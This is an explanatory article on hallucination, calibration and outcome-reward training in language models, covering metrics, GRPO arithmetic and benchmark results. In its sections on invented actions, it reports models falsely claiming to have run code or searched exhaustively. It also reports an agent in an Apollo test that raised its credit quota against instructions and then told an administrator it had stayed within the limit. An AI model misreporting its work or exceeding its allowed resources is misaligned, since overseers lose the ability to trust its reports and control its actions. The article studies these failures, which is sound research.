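# Calibration and hallucination in language models trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes

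## What do hallucination, calibration and outcome-reward training mean, and how are they measured?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next and draws one. A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. About 70% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right.

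Since 2024 developers have built reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives numerical rewards for its attempts and learns to favour whatever earned more. In the standard version, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This is outcome-reward training, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

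### From predicting text to earning rewards

Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. The resulting base model continues text fluently, but some of what it writes is false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this would happen even if the training text contained no errors, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model can learn, unlike spelling. In their simplified mathematical setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

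Outcome-reward training is a form of post-training, which is all training after pretraining. The model answers questions, and a grader scores the answers. The grader may be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a proof checker or another model. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reward, called the binary reward, as 1 if the output matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. A wrong guess and "I don't know" therefore both earn 0.

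How does a reward change a model? The algorithm that most of the relevant experiments use is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step on one question, with invented numbers, goes like this. The question asks for the year in which a small railway station opened, and the answer key has 1887. The model produces eight separate answers. Two give 1887, five give other years, and one is "I don't know". The rewards are therefore 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

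- each answer of 1887 gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73
- each of the other six gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58

These figures are the answers' *advantages*. Every token in an answer, including the working before the final line, receives the whole answer's advantage. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. *COPO* (2025), a paper on a later variant, gives the general rule that answers above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. The algorithm usually keeps each adjustment small by capping how far one step can move a probability and penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model. Damani and colleagues omit the penalty.

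The "I don't know" in this example got −0.58, the same as the wrong years. Each answer of 1887 got +1.73, even if one of them was a lucky guess. *RePO* (2025) points out that when every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero. The reward then has no effect on the model, so a group of seven wrong years and one "I don't know" would teach it nothing about that station, not even to abstain.

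In the original work, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Each group held 64 answers, and a second neural network scored them in place of an answer key.

### Counting hallucinations

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to a paper by Kalai and colleagues, defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. In a typical example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Some researchers instead use the word for any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt, which can include true statements.

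*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions with one right answer each, which makes results easier to count. The questions were chosen to be hard, and each had to draw at least one wrong answer among four from earlier OpenAI models. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions answered correctly. *Abstention* means a not-attempted response, which includes both "I don't know" and advice to look the answer up.

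The incorrect group is broader than the definition of hallucination because it includes wrong answers whatever their tone. For example, a response counts as incorrect if it names the right scorer of a football goal but adds that another player may have scored too and that it is "not totally sure". Wei and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the test's questions are faulty, which adds some noise to the results.

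Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. In OpenAI's comparison of two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

The obvious remedy is to report a hallucination rate, the share of questions answered wrongly. The trouble is that researchers divide by different things. Here are two imaginary models on the same 100 questions:

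| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 35 |
| Abstained | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 35% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 60% | 37% |
| Wrong, as a share of non-correct responses | 38% | 88% |

Model A abstains often, and Model B answers more questions correctly. Wrong answers make up nearly the same share of all questions for both models, and this share measures how often a user will meet a falsehood. As a share of attempted questions, wrong answers are much more common for A, because most of the answers it gives are wrong. As a share of non-correct responses, they are much more common for B, which nearly always gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

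The ranking of real models also depends on the denominator. In the SimpleQA results of Wei and colleagues, Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku was wrong on 19.6% of all questions and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 60.8%. As a share of attempted questions, Haiku has the higher error rate, at 79% against 61%. As a share of non-correct responses, which include unattempted questions, wrong answers make up 21% for Haiku and 98% for GPT-4o.

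*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 specialist questions, calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of non-correct responses, which include partly correct answers. It reports a rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Since the model's accuracy was 39%, this means about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, not 81. Some publications give no denominator. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), which reported more hallucination from o3 than from its predecessor o1, defines the rate only as how often the model hallucinated.

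### Three things called calibration

Papers on language models use "calibration" for three properties, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

**Output probabilities.** Kalai and colleagues explain this sense of calibration with a weather forecaster, a comparison from the statistician A. P. Dawid. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other percentage. A language model's forecasts are the probabilities it gives to its possible outputs. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can read the probabilities it gives to the letters A to D. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on such questions when the format was right. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer, then measured the probability it gave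 that the answer was true.

Pretraining should produce good calibration, because all it does is improve a model's predictions. If a model systematically gives too much probability to one group of texts, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions, so pretraining should shrink the excess. Kalai and colleagues give a short derivation of this for a weak form of calibration that concerns a single cut-off.

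Calibration is harder to measure in reasoning models. Such a model has usually reached its answer in its reasoning before it writes the final response, so the answer's tokens have high probability whether or not the answer is right. Another way to estimate the model's confidence is to ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times.

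**Stated confidence.** A user can also ask the model to write a percentage next to its answer. The model generates this number like any other text, so it may not match the model's underlying probabilities. For OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the frequency of its most common answer in the repeated-question test roughly equalled its accuracy. But when Wei and colleagues asked models for a percentage, all of them, including o1-preview, consistently gave figures higher than their accuracy.

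**Behaviour.** This kind of calibration concerns whether a model answers only when it is sure enough, and how sure is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is better than abstaining when p is greater than L / (1 + L). This break-even point is the *confidence threshold*, t. It is 50% when L is 1, 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. Kalai and colleagues use *behavioral calibration* to mean that a model, given a threshold in its instructions, answers when its probability of being right is above the threshold and abstains otherwise. The model doesn't have to state a percentage. An auditor can run the same questions at several thresholds and compare how accuracy and errors change.

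A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a base model with no information about someone's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But when asked for the birthday, the model picks a date and is wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues also describe the reverse, a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of ordinary text. They later concluded in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that a well-behaved model *should* be poorly calibrated in this sense. If post-training disturbs a model's output probabilities, the change could therefore be harmless or even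 welcome. Overstated confidence percentages in a model's answers are harder to justify, because people read them.

### Scoring stated confidence

Researchers mainly use three measures. To see how they differ, suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of ten answers and gets six right.

To calculate *expected calibration error* (ECE), researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The best possible ECE is zero. If all the answers fall in one group, with average confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.60, the ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

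The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. If a model states a confidence of 0.9 for each of ten answers and gets six right, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong answer contributes 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33.

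*AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. All ten answers have the same confidence, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, which means that confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Now let the model write 60% each time. ECE drops to 0, which is perfect calibration, and the Brier score improves to 0.24. AUROC stays at 0.5. A reader learns that four of the ten answers are probably wrong and gets no hint as to which four, much as if a forecaster announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning. To be useful the percentages have to differ between answers, as in the last row here:

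| Confidence stated on ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Of the three, only the Brier score improves at both steps. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the probability one actually believes gives the best expected score.

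Conversely, confidence scores can rank answers well but be too high or too low overall. Damani and colleagues used the probability of the final answer's tokens as a confidence score for a model they had trained with the binary reward. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, this score had the best AUROC of all the methods they compared, 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36.

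The percentages that the same model stated in words did worse. Its accuracy was 63%, its AUROC was 0.50, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, which are the figures it would get by writing 100% next to every answer. Training had still improved ECE, from 0.53 in the base model, even though the stated confidence ended up carrying no information about which answers were right. ECE fell because accuracy rose from 39.7% towards a confidence that was already near 100%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns about this effect and adds a measure, positive calibration error, that counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. The two measures are equal when a model is overconfident throughout, so the new one has the same problem, and ECE still needs to be reported with accuracy and AUROC.

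Outcome-reward training rewards a model only for correct final answers, and only on questions where the grader has some way of checking them. This might make the model more truthful in general, but people also ask models many other questions and act on the replies. To find out whether the model is more truthful there too, one can measure how often those replies are false and whether the model is less confident when they are.

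## Do reasoning models hallucinate more than the models they replaced?

Some reasoning models have hallucinated more than the models they replaced. In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and reported that both gave more false answers than o1, an earlier reasoning model, on two tests of factual knowledge. On questions about people, o3's hallucination rate was double o1's. Much of that rise came from o3 answering the kinds of questions that o1 had declined. Several later models make far fewer errors, though progress has not been steady.

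### The o3 and o4-mini figures

The numbers come from the two models' system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests at release. The two tests were SimpleQA, the set of short, deliberately hard factual questions, and PersonQA, which OpenAI describes as a dataset of questions and publicly available facts about people. In the table below, the "right" and "wrong" columns are OpenAI's accuracy and hallucination rate, and the other columns are calculated from them.

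| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of attempted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | +31 |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | +26 |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | −12 |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% | +3 |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% | −2 |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% | −59 |

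The arithmetic assumes that both of OpenAI's figures are shares of all questions, but the card leaves this in doubt because its descriptions of the tests refer to accuracy on "attempted answers". The figures can't both be shares of attempted answers, because every attempt is either right or wrong, so they would add up to 100%. For o1 on PersonQA they add up to 63%. If both are shares of all questions, o1 abstained on the other 37%. Kalai and colleagues also used "rate of hallucination" for a share of all questions when they compared o4-mini with its successor five months later. Accuracy could also be a share of all questions and hallucination a share of attempted ones. In that case, o1 would have abstained on about 44% of PersonQA questions and o3 on about 12%, so o3 would still have answered many more questions than o1, with more right answers and more wrong ones.

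The net rise in wrong answers from o1 to o3 on PersonQA comes entirely from o3's greater willingness to answer. Wrong answers equal attempts minus right answers, so they can rise only if a model attempts more questions or gets fewer right. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 did (92 against 63). It got 12 more right and 17 more wrong.

The share of attempts that went wrong rose from 25% to 36%, but this could happen without any loss of knowledge. o1 probably abstained on the questions it found hardest, and a model that attempts those as well will have a higher error rate even if it does equally well on the rest. If o3 got the same results as o1 on the 63 questions that o1 attempted, it got 12 of the other 29 right, or 41%. OpenAI did not publish results for individual questions, so o3 may instead have missed some that o1 got right and answered more than 12 of the other 29 correctly.

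A success rate of 41% is much better than a blind guess at a birthday, but it is below the 50% needed to break even when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a right one. This is why "right minus wrong" falls from 31 to 26. By this kind of scoring, o3 beats o1 only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 of the credit for a right one.

Missing knowledge matters more for o4-mini. On PersonQA, it attempted 21 more questions per 100 than o1 and got 11 fewer right, which makes 32 more wrong answers. About two thirds of that increase comes from attempting more questions and one third from missing knowledge. On SimpleQA, it attempted only 8 more per 100 than o1 and got 27 fewer right, so most of the extra errors there come from missing knowledge. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, reasoning that smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate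 more. The comparison with o1 is also imperfect because o1 is a larger model. The small model that o4-mini replaced, o3-mini, isn't included.

OpenAI wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. This explanation fits the arithmetic and the smaller effect on SimpleQA, where o1 already attempted 91% of the questions, leaving little room for o3 to attempt more. But it doesn't show why o3 answers more readily, and OpenAI said that finding the cause would take more research.

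### Invented actions

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, describes another kind of falsehood. The model had no tools in these tests, so it could not run code, but it often wrote that it had. When a user asked for a random prime number, for example, the model described generating and checking one with a Python program, but the number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake. In another conversation, it wrote that it had run a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro. Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models made false claims about running code more often than its GPT models did.

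Transluce suggested several causes but did not test them. If training rewards only correct answers, a model gains nothing by admitting that it can't do a task. Training with tools might also teach a model to write as though it had them when it doesn't. A third possible cause is that OpenAI's reasoning models did not see their own reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. When a user asked how the model had reached an earlier answer, it had to invent an account or admit that it could not tell. Only the first of these explanations involves the reward for correct answers.

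Halstead and Westover describe a misleading hint that affected a model's account of its work more than its answer. The task was to find the factors of 6340427, and a code comment in the prompt implied that the number was prime. The model nearly always found no factors and concluded that the number was prime, with or without the comment. But it was much more likely to claim falsely that it had searched exhaustively when the comment was included. Halstead and Westover suggest that the cause is deliberative alignment, a stage of training in which OpenAI fine-tunes a model on examples of reasoning about its written rules of behaviour and then applies reinforcement learning. If they are right, such false claims may come from a part of training that has little to do with rewarding correct answers.

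Models sometimes give a false answer even when they have the information to give a true one. The o3 and o4-mini card includes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, in which an agent had 100 computing credits and an instruction not to change the quota. The agent raised the quota to 500. When an administrator asked about the unusual usage, it replied that it had stayed within the original limit. Both new models still scored lower than o1 on Apollo's tests for scheming, which is an improvement on that measure.

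OpenAI now measures false reports of this kind itself. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to provoke false claims about completed actions, access to tools, checks or ongoing background work. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made such claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the task needed a search tool that was not working, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. OpenAI trained both models to reason by reinforcement learning. It ran both tests without the instructions it normally gives its models to discourage such behaviour, so the improvement came from the models themselves.

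### Reasoning models and their non-reasoning siblings

Since o1 was already a reasoning model, comparing it with o3 gives no information about the step from ordinary models to reasoning models. For that, one needs a developer's reasoning model alongside a similar one that answers directly. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has made several such comparisons. It gives a model an article to summarise, and its own detection program, HHEM, flags summaries with content that the article does not support. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* gives results for four pairs:

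| Developer | Non-reasoning and reasoning model | Rate without reasoning | Rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek | V3 and R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and o1 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (both experimental) | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The reasoning model has the higher hallucination rate in every pair, but the gap is about half a percentage point for Google's models and 13 points for Alibaba's Qwen models. Reasoning training does not produce an effect of consistent size across these developers.

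Vectara then tested whether writing out the reasoning caused the extra hallucinations. It put R1's reasoning for each article in V3's prompt and told V3 to use it when writing a summary. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%. So the reasoning text alone did not cause the extra hallucinations. The difference more likely comes from how R1's training changed the way it writes the final summary, though the experiment doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

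The content of the flagged summaries matters even more for interpreting the gap. One article said that a comedian and a rapper hosted a show called *Weekly Idol*. R1's summary correctly called it a South Korean show, but this counted as a hallucination because the article didn't say so. In other summaries, R1 described the film *Rio* as animated and wrote "COVID-19" where the article said only "the disease". Vectara calls these additions benign because a reader who knows the subject would accept them.

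To see how common benign hallucinations were, Vectara drew 50 random pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Any excess in R1's rate has to come from pairs like these. Five people checked them and found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. Excluding the benign cases, 33 for R1 and 7 for V3, leaves 13 and 12, so the two models were almost level. Fifty pairs is a small sample, and Vectara cautions that its way of choosing them may have inflated R1's benign share. Still, the check suggests that R1's high rate comes mostly from adding background knowledge, and most of these additions don't count as hallucinations if a hallucination has to be false.

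The detector is also imperfect. It agreed with the human checkers on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. A later Vectara paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, cites the limits of existing detection methods as the reason for building a new one, which gives a language model human-labelled examples to judge by.

Summarising also differs from answering factual questions because the model is given the article. It therefore has little reason to abstain, and a preference for guessing over saying "I don't know" would not obviously make it add "South Korean" to a summary. Reasoning can also coincide with fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning.

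### From 2025 to late 2026

The largest change in the published SimpleQA figures was between two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 51 fewer than o4-mini, and gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. By a rough estimate, about 4% of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 41% of the extra answers that o3 gave on PersonQA. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

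This complicates OpenAI's remark that small models tend to hallucinate more. A small model knows fewer answers, but it doesn't have to guess when it doesn't know one. Kalai and colleagues argue that knowing one's limits can be easier for a small model. If it knows no Māori, it can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist knowledge from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, can be used to track models from several developers. Its questions cover 42 topics. For the main score, which runs from −100 to 100, Jackson and colleagues subtract the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so abstentions don't change the score. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three of the models tested were more likely to answer a difficult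 question wrongly than correctly.

The top scores are now far higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, which lowers most scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still scores 54, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. Training on the published questions would probably have made the public scores noticeably higher.

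The test's hallucination rate is still the share of non-correct responses that are wrong, and for Gemini 4 Carbon it is 11%. If a is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, its score of 54 means that a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54, so a is about 0.59. Artificial Analysis reports an accuracy of 68% for Claude Fable 5.1, so its score of 46 implies that it answered 22% of questions wrong. The table also includes GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, which took the original version of the test.

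| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Right minus wrong | Wrong, as a share of non-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original test | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, version 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | +46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, version 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | +54 | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the test, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it still usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining. It makes fewer errors than GPT-5 did mainly because it answers more questions correctly. Per 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gives about nine fewer right answers than Claude and 17 fewer wrong ones. Claude is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Gemini is better otherwise. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination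 rate on the test, at 4%. Since Argon is not among the three highest scorers, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so much of its low rate comes from declining to answer.

The earlier Claude Fable 5 had a similar profile. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy and the main score, but only 15th for how rarely it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

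Anthropic's own reports are mixed. Anthropic described hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, compared with Sonnet 4.6. The earlier Claude Mythos Preview often abstained on a hard test in 12 languages, built from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the model's system card, gives 12.1% wrong answers and 55.2% "unsure", which leaves about a third right.

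But in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. OpenAI's o3 showed the same pattern relative to o1 almost a year and a half earlier. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow an instruction to state something false, despite having the correct information, when the harm seems low. Tests of factual recall would not detect this failure of honesty.

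OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra differently, using ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. It checked whether Astra made any error or repeated the reported one. OpenAI writes that Astra makes "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings, which use little reasoning. The comparison may be biased toward Astra. If some of the conversations came from Sol's users, OpenAI selected them because Sol had made errors in them, so a model that made just as many errors in other places would look better. OpenAI also warns that error rates on such hard cases are much higher than in ordinary use.

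The test is also difficult for outsiders to assess. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the card had "barely any details about the evaluation" and did not even give the number of test items (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026).

### Why these comparisons cannot isolate the reward

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-6 Astra to reason, yet error rates rose from o1 to o3 and fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Models trained this way can therefore differ considerably in how much they guess. Comparing the products can't isolate the effect of a right-or-wrong reward, because developers change many things between releases and disclose few of them.

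Model size and training data can also affect hallucination rates. A smaller model such as o4-mini stores fewer facts than o1 regardless of the reward used to train it, and a model trained on more text about minor public figures will do better on PersonQA. OpenAI also trained o3 and o4-mini to search the web and run code while reasoning, and a model trained with these tools might answer more readily even when it doesn't have them. For Astra, OpenAI lists changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, any of which could have reduced false claims.

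Developers disclose little about the reward. OpenAI states that it uses large-scale reinforcement learning, but its system cards do not specify how it scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Developers may also train a model to abstain at a separate stage, which could mask a tendency to guess from an earlier stage. Even DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which share a base model, differ in several parts of their post-training, including R1's use of written examples of long reasoning.

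These comparisons also contain some measurement noise. OpenAI reported o4-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA as 20% in April 2025 and 24% in September, a larger difference than the two points between o3 and o1 on the same test. The 17-point rise in wrong answers on PersonQA is harder to explain as noise, but it comes from a single developer's test of unstated size.

To find the effect of the reward, researchers have to train copies of one model on the same questions and change only the reward for a wrong answer or an "I don't know."

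## Does outcome-reward training itself raise hallucination and overconfidence?

Outcome-reward training makes models less likely to say "I don't know" when a question has no answer. In the few experiments that track a model's confidence during training, the model usually becomes more confident in its wrong answers. The effect on ordinary factual questions is less clear, since some models recall more facts after training and others fewer. Compared with similar models that answer directly, reasoning models state confidence that is closer to their accuracy, but this benefit seems to come from the reasoning they write out, not from the reward.

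### Questions that have no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used the binary reward and PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO in which a second neural network estimates the expected reward. They prompted each model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so this reply never received a reward.

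They then tested the models on three sets of questions that have no answer. UMWP supplied 600 maths word problems, and SelfAware supplied 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The third set was 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had altered to make them unsolvable. In one of these, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the integers start at 1. Without that detail, many different numbers could have been erased, but a model with ordinary outcome-reward training assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

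Refusals became rarer in all four models on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after. Song and colleagues also ran a second version of the training, replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding "I don't know" on those. The table shows how often each model refused after each version.

| Model | UMWP, ordinary training | UMWP, 10% unanswerable | SelfAware, ordinary training | SelfAware, 10% unanswerable |
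|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Both versions use the same model and algorithm, so reinforcement learning itself does not destroy the ability to abstain. Its effect depends on whether training ever rewards abstaining. The smallest model learned to abstain more slowly and needed a training mix with 30% unanswerable problems. Accuracy on ordinary maths problems mostly fell by between zero and five percentage points, and by ten on one small test.

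A model could score 100% on SelfAware by replying "I don't know" to every factual question, so the 99% is less impressive than it looks. All the SelfAware questions in the test were unanswerable, and Song and colleagues did not test the models on factual questions that have answers. Ordinary training removed most of the models' refusals, but there were few to begin with. Early in training, the models refused at most about a fifth of the questions, averaged over the three sets.

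*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions, including some that rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary detail or have no known answer. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. A language model judges whether each response abstains, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

They tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training, to find out which stage changes abstention. The developers first fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on written examples, then trained it on people's preferences between responses, and finally used outcome-reward training on maths problems and on instructions that a program can check. In most categories of question, abstention improved over the first two stages, then fell after the outcome-reward stage. Results were consistent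 between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions. Some of the early improvement may reflect familiarity with the benchmark, because Tülu's training data included part of one of its datasets, but this wouldn't explain the later fall.

The best-known figure from AbstentionBench, an average drop of 24% in abstention, comes from a different comparison. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Neither developer used reinforcement learning for this step. Both used distillation, which means they fine-tuned the chat model on reasoning written by a stronger model. A model can therefore become less likely to abstain after training that uses no rewards. It may be imitating the outcome-trained model that wrote the examples, or training on problems that always have answers may be enough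 to cause the drop, and these comparisons can't show which.

The distilled models often detected that something was wrong, but their final answers were still definite and expressed less uncertainty than their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap in reasoning models, which internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. At least part of the loss therefore comes from models failing to report problems they can detect.

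### Questions that have an answer

Two papers from May 2025 seem to contradict each other on answerable questions whose answers the model does not know.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, sorted released reasoning models by training recipe and compared each with a non-reasoning version on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions. In the full recipe, developers fine-tune the model on examples of long reasoning and then apply outcome-reward training. Some developers skip the examples and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

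| Recipe | Models compared | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Full | GLM-4-32B-Base and GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Full | GLM-4-9B and GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| Full | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
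| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B and DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |

Accuracy rose in all four full-recipe comparisons and mostly fell with reinforcement learning alone. Yao and colleagues also tested five distilled models, and the average accuracy of each over the two tests fell by 0.4 to 9.6 points. They conclude that the full recipe reduces hallucination and that each half alone increases it.

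But these figures measure only accuracy, which could rise by a few points even if wrong answers also rose, as they did from o1 to o3. The Qwen3 comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because both columns come from the same model, once with reasoning off and once with it on.

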